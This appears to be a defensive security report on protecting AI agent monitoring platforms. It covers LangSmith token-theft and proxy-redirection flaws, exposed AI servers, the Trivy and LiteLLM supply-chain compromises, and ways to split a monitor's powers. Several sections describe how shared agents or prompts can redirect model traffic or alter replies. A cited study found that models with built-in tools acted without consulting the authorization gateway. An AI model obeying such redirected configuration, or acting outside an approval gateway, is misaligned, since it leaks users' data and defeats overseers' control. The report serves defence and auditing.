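Other promises are harder to verify. OpenAI says its personnel can't read stored content because they have no copy of the customer's keys. But its software must be able to decrypt the content to scan it, so the promise depends on who can change that software and what else it can send back. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* makes the same point about both companies. It also notes that neither had published an independent audit or the criteria its system uses to judge something unsafe, though the comparison predates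 OpenAI's white paper.

If the scanning software runs inside the customer's cloud account, the customer can restrict its network connections so that only a short alert can leave. If it runs at the provider, the full text must be sent there. Anthropic tells customers to expect fees for data leaving their cloud account (egress), which suggests that at least some scanning happens elsewhere. Remote attestation could let customers check software that runs at the provider, but neither company promises it in its announcement.

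For a company that already runs a monitor, either system creates a second store of agent conversations that an outside AI provider has standing permission to read. Cursor gave Fireworks similar permission over its bucket. The provider gains no new text, because it has already seen every prompt once, but an intruder who stole its access could read weeks of past conversations instead of only those passing through at the time. The company should limit the provider's permission to that one store, log every read, and keep nothing there for longer than the provider requires.

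## Securing the monitoring platform's accounts and servers

An intruder with a valid login can read the sessions a monitoring tool has recorded, wherever the company stores them. Researchers have found several flaws in LangChain's LangSmith that could have given an attacker a user's login or a copy of a company's data. The standard installation of some other monitoring tools did not require a login.

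### How a link could give away a LangSmith account

When someone logs in to a web service, their browser receives a session token, a string it sends with later requests in place of the password. The service treats anyone who presents the token as that user.

LangSmith Studio is a web interface that can fetch data from LangSmith's own servers or from a server the developer chooses. A link to Studio could specify the server, and Studio did not check whether it was trusted. If a logged-in user opened a link that named an attacker's server, Studio sent the user's token there. Miggo Security, which found the flaw, says that visiting a malicious web page was enough, since the page could open the link itself. Training people to spot fake login pages would not have helped, because the attack didn't use one. A second login step, such as a code from a phone, would not have helped either, because the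 user had already completed it.

The attacker could then do anything that user could do in their workspace. For most users that included reading traces, and for some it included changing settings or deleting projects. Stolen tokens expired after five minutes, according to MITRE's entry in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws, *LangSmith Studio has URL Parameter Injection Vulnerability that Enables Token Theft* (2026). At a hypothetical rate of 50 traces a second, a script could still download 15,000 in that time. Every cloud customer was vulnerable, but the attacker had to fool at least one person at each company, so nobody could have used this flaw to take all customers' traces at once.

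Miggo reported the flaw to LangChain on 1 December 2025. Miggo gives two dates for the cloud service's repair, 15 and 20 December, and dates the self-hosted patch to 20 December. Studio now contacts only servers on a list the user has approved. LangChain published an advisory on 7 January 2026, and the flaw's catalogue entry, CVE-2026-25750, followed on 4 March.

The severity score to use for this flaw is 8.5 on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. GitHub assigned that score under version 4.0, and it is the only one in the official record. The US government's vulnerability database shows the same score in NVD's *CVE-2026-25750 Detail* and has not added its own. Tenable's *CVE-2026-25750* (2026) lists the 8.5 along with scores of 9.4 and 8.1 from two other versions of CVSS, and all three count as "high". The 9.4 comes from the outdated version 2, which has no separate entry for whether the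 victim has to do something first.

Miggo showed that the attack was possible, but nobody has reported a real one, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it reviewed the entry in March. Tenable also lists an EPSS score of about 0.05%, which is the estimated chance that attackers will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days.

### Prompts that redirect an application's traffic

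LangSmith users can share prompts and ready-made agents through a public library, LangChain Hub. A shared agent could include the address of a proxy, a server that passes requests on to an AI model. In June 2025 the security company Noma disclosed a flaw it called AgentSmith, which had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The Hacker News reported that an attacker could share an agent whose settings sent all its traffic through the attacker's proxy. Someone who tried the agent would get normal-looking answers while the attacker collected their prompts, documents and model keys. If they copied the agent into their company's workspace, the traffic would continue to leak.

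Unlike someone who steals stored traces, an attacker using the proxy would see nothing from before the victim adopted the agent. They would see every later request, though, along with its key, which a trace might well leave out. Redaction and short retention periods would not help, because they protect only the monitor's stored copy. The proxy could probably also change the model's replies, which might let the attacker influence what the application did next if it was an agent.

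Noma reported the problem on 29 October 2024, and LangChain fixed it eight days later, partly by warning users who copy an agent that uses a custom proxy. The published account describes no real attacks.

The same weakness also appeared in the LangSmith SDK, which developers build into their applications to send traces and fetch prompts. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), a July 2026 advisory with a score of 7.1, explains that a prompt fetched from the public library can set the model's address and other options as well as the text. An application that fetched a stranger's prompt could therefore send its requests, and the keys that go with them, to that stranger. Newer versions of the SDK (0.8.0 for Python and 0.6.0 for JavaScript) do not fetch public prompts unless the developer turns on an option whose name begins with "dangerously".

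The change doesn't cover prompts from the company's own workspace. An attacker with a leaked LangSmith key could edit one of those, and every application that fetches it would load the new version without warning. Write access to the monitoring platform would therefore give the attacker some control over running applications. OSV advises treating prompts as "executable configuration" and reviewing them like code.

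Two smaller SDK flaws also became public in 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25528* (2026) describes one that could send trace data to an attacker's address, and GitLab's *GHSA-f4xh-w4cj-qxq8* (2026) describes one that could copy a file from an application's server into a trace. Neither advisory describes an actual attack.

| Flaw | Made public | What the attacker supplied | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
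| AgentSmith | June 2025 | A shared agent | Live prompts, files and model keys |
| CVE-2026-25750 | January 2026 | A link | A session token, and so an account |
| CVE-2026-25528 | February 2026 | Part of a web request | Trace data |
| GHSA-f4xh-w4cj-qxq8 | June 2026 | A web request | Files on the application's server |
| PYSEC-2026-2582 | July 2026 | A public prompt | Live prompts and model keys |

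In four of the five published LangSmith flaws, the software sent data to an address that an outsider had chosen. In the fifth, the file flaw, it sent the wrong data to the right place. Five published flaws don't mean LangSmith is less safe than its competitors, since researchers tend to look hardest at popular products.

### Phoenix's new defaults

Earlier documentation for Phoenix, Arize's open-source tracing tool, states that it "deploys with authentication disabled" because users might be trying it for the first time or running it inside a private network. Anyone who could reach a server left on this setting could read its traces. If the operator turned authentication on, the initial administrator password was "admin".

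According to the release notes from Arize (2026), since version 21 Phoenix has accepted connections only from the machine it runs on unless the operator opens it to a network, in which case it turns on authentication. This includes installations that use Docker, a common way of packaging server software. Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability* (2026) dates the release to 30 October 2026 and adds that operators now have to change the default administrator password before the first login.

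Some defaults are still weak. According to Arize's current settings page, the initial password is "admin" unless the operator sets another, and four-character passwords are allowed. Phoenix also keeps traces forever unless someone sets a limit. Authentication turns on automatically only if the operator has left its setting blank, so a company that once turned it off by hand should check that the upgrade did not keep the old setting.

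Upgrading also takes planning, because once authentication is on, Phoenix rejects traces from any application that has no key. A hurried upgrade could leave a gap in the record, and an operator who finds the dashboard empty may be tempted to turn authentication off again.

The OpenTelemetry Collector, a widely used program that receives and forwards traces, also used to accept connections from any network by default. OpenTelemetry's *Hardening the Collector Episode 1* describes how the project added a warning in 2022 and changed the default in June 2024, after a security audit.

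### How many servers are exposed

No public count of exposed monitoring servers seems to exist. The nearest evidence comes from scans of other AI software. *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* (Marr) describes the security company Intruder's scan of about a million services. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports the security company Wiz's scan of LiteLLM, a popular gateway.

| Software | Use | Servers found on the internet | Share open to anyone |
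|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs AI models | Over 5,200 | About 31% |
| LiteLLM | Gateway to AI models | About 3,000 | Nearly 10%, including servers that accept a default key |
| Langflow | Builds agents | Over 300 | About 8% |
| Flowise | Builds agents | Over 2,650 | About 3% |
| Open WebUI | Chat interface | Over 12,000 | About 0.2% |

The shares vary more than a hundredfold, so their average would be a poor guess for Phoenix or any other monitor. Marr's team read the source code of several projects and blames their defaults, since many had no authentication on a fresh installation. If that is right, older Phoenix servers could be nearer the top of the table than the bottom. The sample is also not random, because Intruder looked for servers with names like "ai" or "llm".

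*Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the scanning company Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI software in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier. The largest group, 113,926 servers, ran n8n, an automation tool that stores credentials for the systems it connects. Censys could read the version on 89% of these, and 76% of those, or about 77,000 servers, ran a version with at least one critical flaw. Censys cautions that exposure alone doesn't prove that a server is vulnerable or that anyone has broken in.

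eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz set up decoys resembling LiteLLM gateways and recorded real attempts to steal credentials and run commands. Nobody has published a similar experiment with monitoring servers, but a company with an open one should assume that attackers will find it.

### Checking what outsiders can reach

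An auditor of a monitoring platform can start with network exposure, because most other weaknesses are harder to exploit on a server that outsiders can't reach. The best evidence is a dated scan, run from outside the company's network, of all its public addresses. A network diagram is weaker evidence because it shows the intended setup, which may differ from the actual one. For Phoenix, the scan has to include the port that receives traces as well as the one that serves the web interface.

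A scan of known addresses can miss a server that a developer set up for a trial and forgot. Intruder found many of its targets in public logs of website certificates, and an auditor can search the same logs for the company's domain names.

The auditor should next try every default login in the product's documentation and record each refusal. The test is worth repeating on a new server built from the company's own installation template, because a password written into the template will be on every server built from it.

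A limit on failed logins does little to protect an easily guessed password. By default, Phoenix locks an account for five minutes after five wrong passwords, which still allows up to 1,440 guesses a day. At that rate, an attacker would need about five months on average to guess a random password of four lower-case letters, which has 456,976 possibilities. But few people choose passwords at random, and an attacker would try "admin" within the first five guesses. Phoenix has an optional policy that requires at least 12 characters of mixed types, and the auditor can check whether it is on by trying to set a short password.

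### Checking accounts and tokens

A company should connect the monitor to its central login service so that people who leave lose access everywhere at once. The auditor can ask for the monitor's list of accounts, compare it with the current staff list, and look for any account that still has its own password.

Central login can also let in too many people. In Phoenix, new users who sign in this way become viewers by default, and viewers can read every trace. If the company hasn't restricted which groups may sign in, any employee with a company account could probably read every developer's sessions. The company can test the restriction by having an employee outside the approved groups try to log in and checking that the login is refused.

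Phoenix can refuse commands that another website sends through a logged-in user's browser, but this protection is off until the operator lists the trusted addresses. An auditor should see that list and the result of a harmless test request from an address not on it.

Short token lifetimes limit the damage from a theft like the one Miggo described, unless the thief can use a five-minute session to create a key that lasts for years. Arize's *OAuth2 Authorization Server* (2026) describes short-lived tokens that Phoenix introduced in July for its command-line program and coding agents. Phoenix no longer lets one key create another, but a logged-in session can still create keys. Phoenix's system keys also keep working after the account of the administrator who made them is deleted.

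A written policy on token lifetimes is therefore not enough to show that the server enforces them. An auditor should ask for a list of all keys with their owners, creation dates and expiry dates, and then test one. If the server accepts a token before its stated expiry and refuses it afterwards, that is good evidence of enforcement. The auditor should also delete a test user and check whether that user's old token and keys still work.

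### Checking where data can go

The LangSmith cases show why a platform needs a list of allowed destinations and must block all others, as Studio now does. A firewall on the monitor's server would not have stopped the theft of session tokens, because the victim's browser sent them. When an application fetches prompts, a firewall around the application can help, because the redirected requests start there.

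An auditor should therefore ask for the approved list and two tests. In the first, somebody configures the platform to use a harmless server that the company owns but hasn't approved. In the second, an application that uses the platform tries to contact that server directly. Both attempts should fail and appear in a log. The auditor should also see who reviewed the last few changes to shared prompts, because an edit that fixes a spelling mistake can also replace an approved model address.

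It is harder for a buyer to check that one customer can't read another's records, because the vendor holds most of the evidence. In a good test, the tester logs in as one of two trial customers, requests the other's records by their identifiers, and repeats the attempt in the dashboard, search, exports and attachments. A vendor should be able to show a recent report of such a test by an outside tester, which is much stronger evidence than a certificate that the vendor has an access policy. Some vendors may also let customers run the test themselves.

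Companies that host their own monitor still have to control what each team can read. A flaw in the LangSmith SDK could have let a junior workspace member read files from a server they weren't allowed to log in to. Phoenix lets every user read all the traces on a server, so teams that must not see each other's traces need separate servers.

### Checking that patches arrive

Three of the five LangSmith flaws were in the SDK, so even customers who leave the hosting to LangChain have to update every application that includes the SDK. An auditor should ask for the version number the monitoring server reports and the SDK version in every application that sends it traces, because these are stronger evidence of an update than a closed ticket.

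When a company installs a patch matters as much as which version it runs. CVE-2026-25750 had no workaround, and its self-hosted patch came out 74 days before the flaw appeared in the public catalogue. A company that relied on a scanner fed by that catalogue could have run the vulnerable version for all that time without an alert. To avoid this, somebody has to follow the vendor's own advisories and release notes. For the last three serious flaws, the auditor can compare the date each patch was released with the date the company installed it.

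This flaw had a forecast 0.05% chance of being attacked anywhere in the world, so companies that patch in order of predicted attacks would have put it near the bottom of the list. The forecast doesn't measure how much a particular company would lose. A company whose monitor holds two years of sessions from every developer should probably install any high-severity patch for it within days, after checking that the update comes from the vendor, since attackers sometimes publish malicious releases.

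## Securing updates, packages and gateways

Installing a patch quickly helps only if the patch is genuine. An attacker who gets malicious code into an official release can reach everyone who installs it. Tools that inspect other systems are especially useful for this kind of attack because they need broad read access, they often run with high privileges, and companies tend to exempt them from other security checks so that they work properly. Watcher's client runs on every developer's machine, so a malicious version could read anything there that the developer can.

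### SolarWinds

SolarWinds' Orion software monitors the networks of large organisations. Intruders got into the system that built Orion and hid a back door in updates released from March 2020. SolarWinds signed these updates as usual. A digital signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, so customers who checked the signature saw a genuine SolarWinds product. The back door stayed secret until December, when the security company FireEye found it while investigating a break-in to its own systems.

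In January 2021 the FBI, CISA and two American intelligence agencies estimated that about 18,000 customers were affected, and said the intruders had gone further with far fewer of them. The next month the White House put that smaller group at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6% of those affected. The American government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, which was after particular organisations. Criminals who can sell almost any working credential have less reason to be selective.

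### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known flaws in software. Many companies run it in their build pipelines, the automated systems that test, assemble and publish their programs. These pipelines often hold publishing credentials, which a malicious scanner can steal.

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline to steal a privileged token, according to a timeline in TechNadu (2026). Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, but did not revoke all the old ones at once. According to the advisory reproduced by GCVE (2026), an attacker with a token that still worked could have copied the new credentials during that time. Aqua Security (2026) later described its response as "incomplete early containment".

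On 19 March the attackers, a criminal group known as TeamPCP, published a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed the code behind older versions. Developers often choose a version by its tag, a label that anyone who controls the project can usually move to different code. According to NopalCyber's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), the attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on a component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's pipelines. A company that had used the same version number for months could therefore receive the malware without changing anything.

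The pipeline of the AI gateway LiteLLM installed the security scanner Trivy without specifying a version. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) describes how the malicious scanner stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. On 24 March the attackers used it to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later.

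In the first version, the malware ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway, and in the second it ran whenever any Python program started. The malware collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also installed a back door named "System Telemetry Service", a disguise similar to the one in the malicious Cursor extension. The back door checked the attackers' server every five minutes for a new program to run.

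Callum McMahon of the research company FutureSearch noticed the attack because the malware had a bug. Each copy started another Python program, which started another copy, until McMahon's computer ran out of memory. An add-on for Cursor had installed LiteLLM automatically as a dependency, a package that another package needs. When people discussed the problem on LiteLLM's GitHub page, the attackers posted 88 comments in 102 seconds and used a maintainer's account to close the discussion.

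### How long the malicious versions were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the compromised packages were on PyPI for "about 40 minutes", and many later accounts repeat that figure. Snyk says about three hours. An alert from NHS Digital (2026), the technology arm of England's health service, supports Snyk's figure, reporting that PyPI quarantined the packages at 13:38 UTC, 2 hours and 59 minutes after the first upload. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026), published the same day, says at least two hours.

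The packages were more likely available for two to three hours than for 40 minutes. McMahon opened the public report at 11:48, and a 40-minute window would mean PyPI had quarantined them almost half an hour earlier. PyPI could have received a private warning before then, but none of these accounts mentions one. Snyk and NHS Digital agree on 13:38, but they may have taken their times from the same source, so the agreement may not be independent confirmation.

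The difference affects how many people could have installed the malware. Developers download LiteLLM about 3.4 million times a day. At an even rate, that is about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 425,000 in three hours, although many of those would have been of older versions. A company checking its own records should follow LiteLLM's advice, which covers every installation until 16:00 UTC, rather than rely on either duration. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages by then, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

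### What the exposure figures count

In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had potentially exposed more than 2,500 organisations (Willing, 2026, *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach*). CloudSEK had obtained stolen files and logs from confidential sources. It tried to match each file to an organisation using clues such as the machine's name and the email domains of developers whose code was on the machine, and labelled each match as high or medium confidence.

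The Hacker News (2026) warns that the total is "not a victim count". The attackers stole the files, but a match is only a judgement about whose systems the files came from. For instance, files from a contractor's machine could contain a client's name. The files also don't show whether the credentials in them still worked or whether anyone used them.

The estimate could also be too low. GitGuardian (2026) reports that many of the stolen records contain no email address, domain or machine name, so nobody knows whom to warn. The security company Hudson Rock linked 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 organisations, or about 48 each. Its archive contained 433,909 files, so CloudSEK's widely repeated figure of 434,000 affected pipelines probably counts files or individual runs, and one pipeline can run many times a day.

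Most of these organisations were already exposed through Trivy before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared, according to CloudSEK's analysis as summarised by NopalCyber. LiteLLM therefore does not account for all 2,500.

The malware stole credentials, and none of these accounts mentions it searching for agents' logs or traces. The attack is good evidence that criminals use trusted tools to reach many companies at once, but not that they want the data that monitors record. They could still have used the back door to copy traces later.

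Snyk lists two tools for tracing AI applications, Arize's Phoenix and LangWatch, among the projects that moved to block the malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. A customer who installed a monitoring tool that morning could have received the malware if the tool depended on LiteLLM, even if the tool's own code was clean.

### The October attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM paused its releases for a week and rebuilt its pipeline, but attackers breached the new one seven months later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to May, when somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for running agents. The company removed the file containing the key but never cancelled the key itself.

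On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform. Its agents needed to propose changes to LiteLLM's code, so the company had given it a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the whole GitHub organisation. The attacker took that token, then stole the tokens of two engineers.

LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office to publish a release. It had relaxed that rule a few days earlier to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. On 21 October the attacker pointed the release process at malicious code, started it with one stolen token and approved it with another.

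The resulting version, 1.107.0, was available on PyPI for under two hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads and saw the attacker trying stolen Amazon cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the upload, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. As of late October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Nobody has identified the attacker, though Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP over the earlier campaign.

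The three attacks defeat different defences. The table shows whether each defence would have protected a customer.

| Defence | SolarWinds, 2020 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on an exact earlier version | Until the next upgrade | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting a week before installing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checking the vendor's signature | No | Possibly, if LiteLLM had signed its packages | No |
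| Comparing the package with public source code | Not possible | Yes | Probably |
| Internal mirror that holds back new releases | No | Yes | Yes |
| Short-lived publishing credentials at the vendor | No | Possibly | No |
| No long-lived model keys in the gateway | Not relevant | Less to steal | Less to steal |

### Pinning versions and waiting

Pinning a dependency means naming the exact version that the installer must use. If LiteLLM had pinned the Trivy scanner to a safe copy before the March attack, the scanner could not have stolen the publishing token. Customers who had pinned LiteLLM to 1.82.6 did not receive the malware, and LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies. In October, the attackers' release also went out as a Docker image. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the labels "latest" and "main-stable"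 both pointed to it, so customers whose servers followed either label could have installed it automatically.

Pinning a version number does not always keep malware out. Companies that had pinned Trivy's GitHub component by tag got the malware when the attackers moved the tags. Those that had pinned it by commit hash, a fingerprint computed from the code, were safe because changed code has a different fingerprint. Users of version 0.35.0 were also safe because GitHub had locked its tag. Companies also have to pin the dependencies of their dependencies, or they can receive a package the way McMahon did.

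Every pinned version eventually needs updating, and waiting before installing a new release makes that safer. A company that installed only versions at least a week old would have avoided all the malicious LiteLLM versions. A three-day wait might not have been enough for Trivy, because Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who downloaded certain Trivy images over a period of more than three days. Waiting also doesn't protect against moved tags, because malicious code placed under an existing tag appears to be an old version.

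Waiting to install an update works only if someone discovers the malware in the meantime. Trend Micro argues that people noticed the March attack only because the attackers' code had a bug, and that with better code the attackers would have kept stealing secrets unnoticed. Automated scanning makes discovery depend less on luck. Sonatype says the package filter it sells blocked both versions within seconds. But the SolarWinds back door went unnoticed for about nine months, and no company can wait that long for every update.

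### When a patch cannot wait

On 15 October, Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, reported that users should patch LiteLLM immediately. Six days later, the newest version of LiteLLM was malware. A company that had responded by setting its servers to always fetch the latest release could have replaced a serious flaw with malware, which is worse.

Staying on an old version is dangerous too. In March, LiteLLM told users to stay on 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer release. In April, a flaw in how the gateway checks API keys became public (CVE-2026-42208). It could let an attacker send commands to the gateway's database, and LiteLLM said it affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Anyone who had pinned 1.82.6 in March and not updated since was still running a vulnerable gateway.

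Suppose, with invented figures, that one release in 500 is malicious and that malicious releases are always discovered within a week. Waiting a week to install then avoids a 0.2% risk. If the release fixes a known flaw, and attackers have a 0.5% chance each day of using that flaw against the company's server, waiting a week adds a risk of 1 − 0.995^7, or about 3.4%, so patching at once is safer. If outsiders can't reach the server and the daily chance is only 0.01%, waiting a week adds about 0.07%, and waiting is safer. This comparison assumes that both kinds of breach would do equal harm, which they may not.

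Most releases fix nothing urgent, so a company can wait a week before installing updates by default and let a named person waive the wait for security fixes. That person should read the vendor's advisory and install the exact version it names, not just the newest one. In October, that would have meant installing the release that fixed the reported flaws and skipping 1.107.0.

LiteLLM releases its most serious fixes privately first, to give companies with access time to test and install them. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) argues that attackers with AI agents can immediately use a public patch to work out an attack. Everyone else is at risk if a fix leaks before its public release. A monitoring vendor could do the same, and a customer should ask how to get early access.

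### Signatures and source code

Python's installer can check that a package matches the fingerprint PyPI lists for it. According to Snyk, the malicious LiteLLM versions published in March passed this check because the attackers used LiteLLM's real credentials to publish them. A signature from LiteLLM's own pipeline would have been harder to fake, because the attackers uploaded their files directly to PyPI. But LiteLLM began signing its Docker images only after the attack, and a signature protects only customers whose installers refuse unsigned files.

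LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware in October, so the signature gave no protection. Since November LiteLLM has used keyless signing, in which the pipeline gets a certificate that lasts a few minutes and identifies the process that requested it. This leaves no stored signing key to steal, but an attacker who controls the pipeline can still get a valid signature.

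Comparing a package with the project's public source code would have caught more. LiteLLM checked its earlier releases this way, file by file, after the March attack. The malicious code in the March packages was never in LiteLLM's public code, and in October the attacker pointed the release process at a different repository, so a customer who made the comparison before installing would probably have seen the difference both times. This check is a lot of work for a small company, though, and customers of a closed-source monitor can't do it at all. They can ask whether the vendor has an independent party rebuild each release and compare the results.

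### Internal mirrors

An internal mirror is a company's own copy of the packages it uses. Developers and servers install from the mirror, and only the mirror contacts PyPI. This gives the company one place to enforce a waiting period, block a bad version and look up who installed it.

A mirror that simply fetches whatever someone requests would have passed on the malicious LiteLLM versions, and might have kept serving them from its cache after PyPI had removed them. An auditor can test the rule by trying to install a harmless package published that morning. The mirror should refuse it, and any attempt by a build machine to connect directly to PyPI should also fail.

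Attackers also target mirrors. In the Cursor incident, the attacker changed only the cached copies of an extension, so a mirror needs its own access controls and regular checks against the originals.

Allowing build machines to contact only a short list of known sites can help if malware does get in. The March malware sent stolen data to a web address that the attackers had registered only the day before, which a machine restricted this way could not have reached. But according to NopalCyber, if that route failed, the malware could create a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and upload the data there. Most build machines need access to GitHub, so the company would also have to limit what the machine's GitHub token can do.

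### Short-lived publishing credentials

The attackers could use LiteLLM's stolen PyPI token because it worked outside the pipeline. A publisher can instead have PyPI give one identified pipeline job a token that expires within minutes. That would have made the March attack harder, but malware running in the publishing job could still have requested a token and used it immediately. The scanner therefore needs to run in a separate job with no permission to publish.

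LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* (2026) describes a new pipeline that uses both isolated environments and temporary credentials. The October attacker got around these protections by taking over an account that could change the pipeline's rules. Temporary credentials don't help much if a permanent one can override them. A customer can ask its monitoring vendor how many people can change the release process on their own, and whether any automated tool or agent has a token that lets it do the same.

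### Model keys in the gateway

Gateways attract attackers because they store keys. Snyk notes that companies increasingly use LiteLLM as a central gateway with credentials for several AI providers, so one infected machine can expose more than an ordinary application would. According to Cornelißen, the October malware copied these keys directly from the gateway's database.

An attacker may be able to steal a gateway's credentials without a malicious update. Shriki found that one part of the LiteLLM gateway accepted any made-up token as a valid login, and confirmed that this worked on hundreds of servers. Shriki also found that a logged-in user could misuse the custom guardrail feature to take full control of the gateway's machine and then steal its cloud credentials.

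Moving the keys into a separate secret store, from which the gateway fetches them as needed, protects them if someone steals a copy of the gateway's database, but does less against malware on the gateway itself. The March malware searched Amazon's secret stores using whatever access the infected machine had. A gateway should therefore be able to fetch only the keys it uses, and the store should record each request.

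Having no lasting keys is better still. Some cloud services let a gateway call AI models with temporary credentials tied to the machine's identity. The October malware collected these too, but they soon expire. If a provider offers only permanent keys, the company can give each team its own key with a spending limit, which caps the bill if a key is stolen.

None of this fully protects a gateway that an attacker controls, because the attacker can send requests through it for as long as they have access. But moving the keys from the gateway to developers would probably be worse. A company with 500 developers would then have copies on 500 laptops, in the kinds of settings files that Kramer's toolkit finds.

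Keys can also leak from a gateway into the monitor. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug unrelated to the attacks. If a custom guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM wrote the request's login header, including any API key in it, to its spending logs and the traces it sent to monitoring tools. This could happen without an agent reading the key, so a company that sends gateway traces to its monitor should search them for the gateway's own keys.

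## Limiting the monitor's powers and protecting its records

Attackers don't need malicious code if a tool's ordinary features can do the damage. In March 2026, attackers reportedly used Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage employees' devices, to wipe thousands of devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company (McCann, 2026, *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*). The group that took responsibility claimed to have wiped more than 200,000.

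A week after the attack, CISA (2026) advised companies to give each administrative role as few permissions as possible and to require a second administrator's approval for device wipes, scripts and changes to permissions. The advice covers device management software in general, but a monitor with a client on every developer's machine is similar enough for it to apply.

### Which powers to separate

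| Power | What an attacker could do with it | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking actions | Halt every agent, or approve harmful actions | Fixed rules that no grading score can overturn |
| Changing policy | Switch off review on every machine | A second person's approval for each change |
| Installing software | Run any program on every machine | A separate system for installing programs |
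| Holding model keys | Run up bills with the model provider | Keys only in the components that call models, with a spending limit |
| Deleting records | Destroy evidence | A copy under different administrators |

Being able to change policy can give someone as much power as being able to install software. The settings that Apollo documents for Watcher control the monitoring itself, such as which agents it covers, whether blocking is on, and which calls to allow, question or deny. The equivalent settings for Claude Code can also include hooks, which run commands on developers' machines. Anthropic's *Server managed settings* gives the example of an audit script that runs after every file edit across an organisation. An attacker who could edit these settings could try to run their own script instead. Developers in interactive sessions see an approval dialog first, but many would probably accept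 what looks like a routine company update. A company should protect a policy system that can deliver commands as carefully as the system it uses to install software.

A component that decides whether an agent may act doesn't need the power to act itself. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks an action before it happens and, by default, only returns a verdict. The policy and the secret keys are on a separate server for which the agent has no credentials, so a manipulated agent can't rewrite its own rules. Kodathala tested 15 models against eight attack scenarios. The fully tested models refused 38% to 100% of the attacks on their own, and no attack succeeded with the gateway. The check added at most 0.03 milliseconds.

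The separation failed when the agents had another way to act. In tests with two agent programs, Kodathala left their built-in file, web and command tools switched on, and the model used those without consulting the gateway. Protecting the gateway's server also becomes more important, because an attacker who fully controls it defeats the whole design.

The text a grading model reads can mislead it, so it should not have broad powers. In Watcher, the model can score a call but can't override an administrator's rules against particular commands.

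### Which credentials each part of Watcher holds

Of the four Watcher server programs with database credentials, only two also hold keys for model providers, according to Apollo Research.

| Program | Database credentials | Model provider keys | What an attacker who took it over could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Yes | Yes | Read and alter records, send settings to every machine, use the model keys |
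| Operation worker, which writes reviews and summaries | Yes | Yes | Read and alter records, use the model keys, send false Slack alerts if Slack is connected |
| Grading scheduler | Yes | No | Stop scheduled reviews, and possibly read or alter records |
| Retention worker | Yes | No | Delete records, and possibly read or alter them |

What an attacker could do with a stolen database login depends on its permissions. Postgres can restrict an account to particular tables and columns. The scheduler uses the database to list the organisations whose sessions need grading, so an account limited to that list would give a thief almost nothing. The retention worker has to delete messages but probably doesn't need to read their text. A company that wants narrower accounts should test them on a copy of the system first, and again after each upgrade, since a new version may need access to additional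 tables.

Network rules can add a second limit. The retention worker never contacts a model provider, so a firewall can confine it to the database. The firewall can also confine the scheduler to the database and the API, which are all it needs. An intruder in either program would then have no direct way to send stolen traces out of the company. The operation worker is harder to confine because it has to send session content to outside providers.

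The four programs in the table all run from the same software image, so a flaw in their shared code could be present in all of them. An outsider would still have trouble reaching most of them, because Apollo Research's *Deployment example* keeps the database, the scheduler and the retention worker internal and routes outside connections to the API and the dashboard. The API needs the most protection because it is the easiest of the four to reach and an attacker would gain the most from compromising it.

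### Requiring a second person

By default, one administrator can change the settings of every Watcher client. Companies that host Watcher themselves can instead supply the settings as a read-only file, so that the API rejects all edits, including an administrator's. Apollo Research recommends this when "no single admin should be able to change the client settings". The company edits the file in a code repository, where it can require a second person to review each change.

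Keeping the settings in a repository file protects against a stolen administrator login, but not against an intruder on the API server, which still sends the settings to the machines. It also gives control of the settings to whoever controls the repository. The file adds very little protection if one engineer can approve their own change there, or if an agent holds a powerful repository token like the one an attacker stole from LiteLLM's agent platform in October.

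Watcher has a similar gap in its rules for reading traces. A company can require administrators to get approval before they open other people's sessions. But anyone with permission to review these requests can approve their own, and anyone who can change the organisation's settings can turn the requirement off. Self-hosting customers can define roles that give the two permissions to different teams, which at least reduces the number of people who can get around the rule alone.

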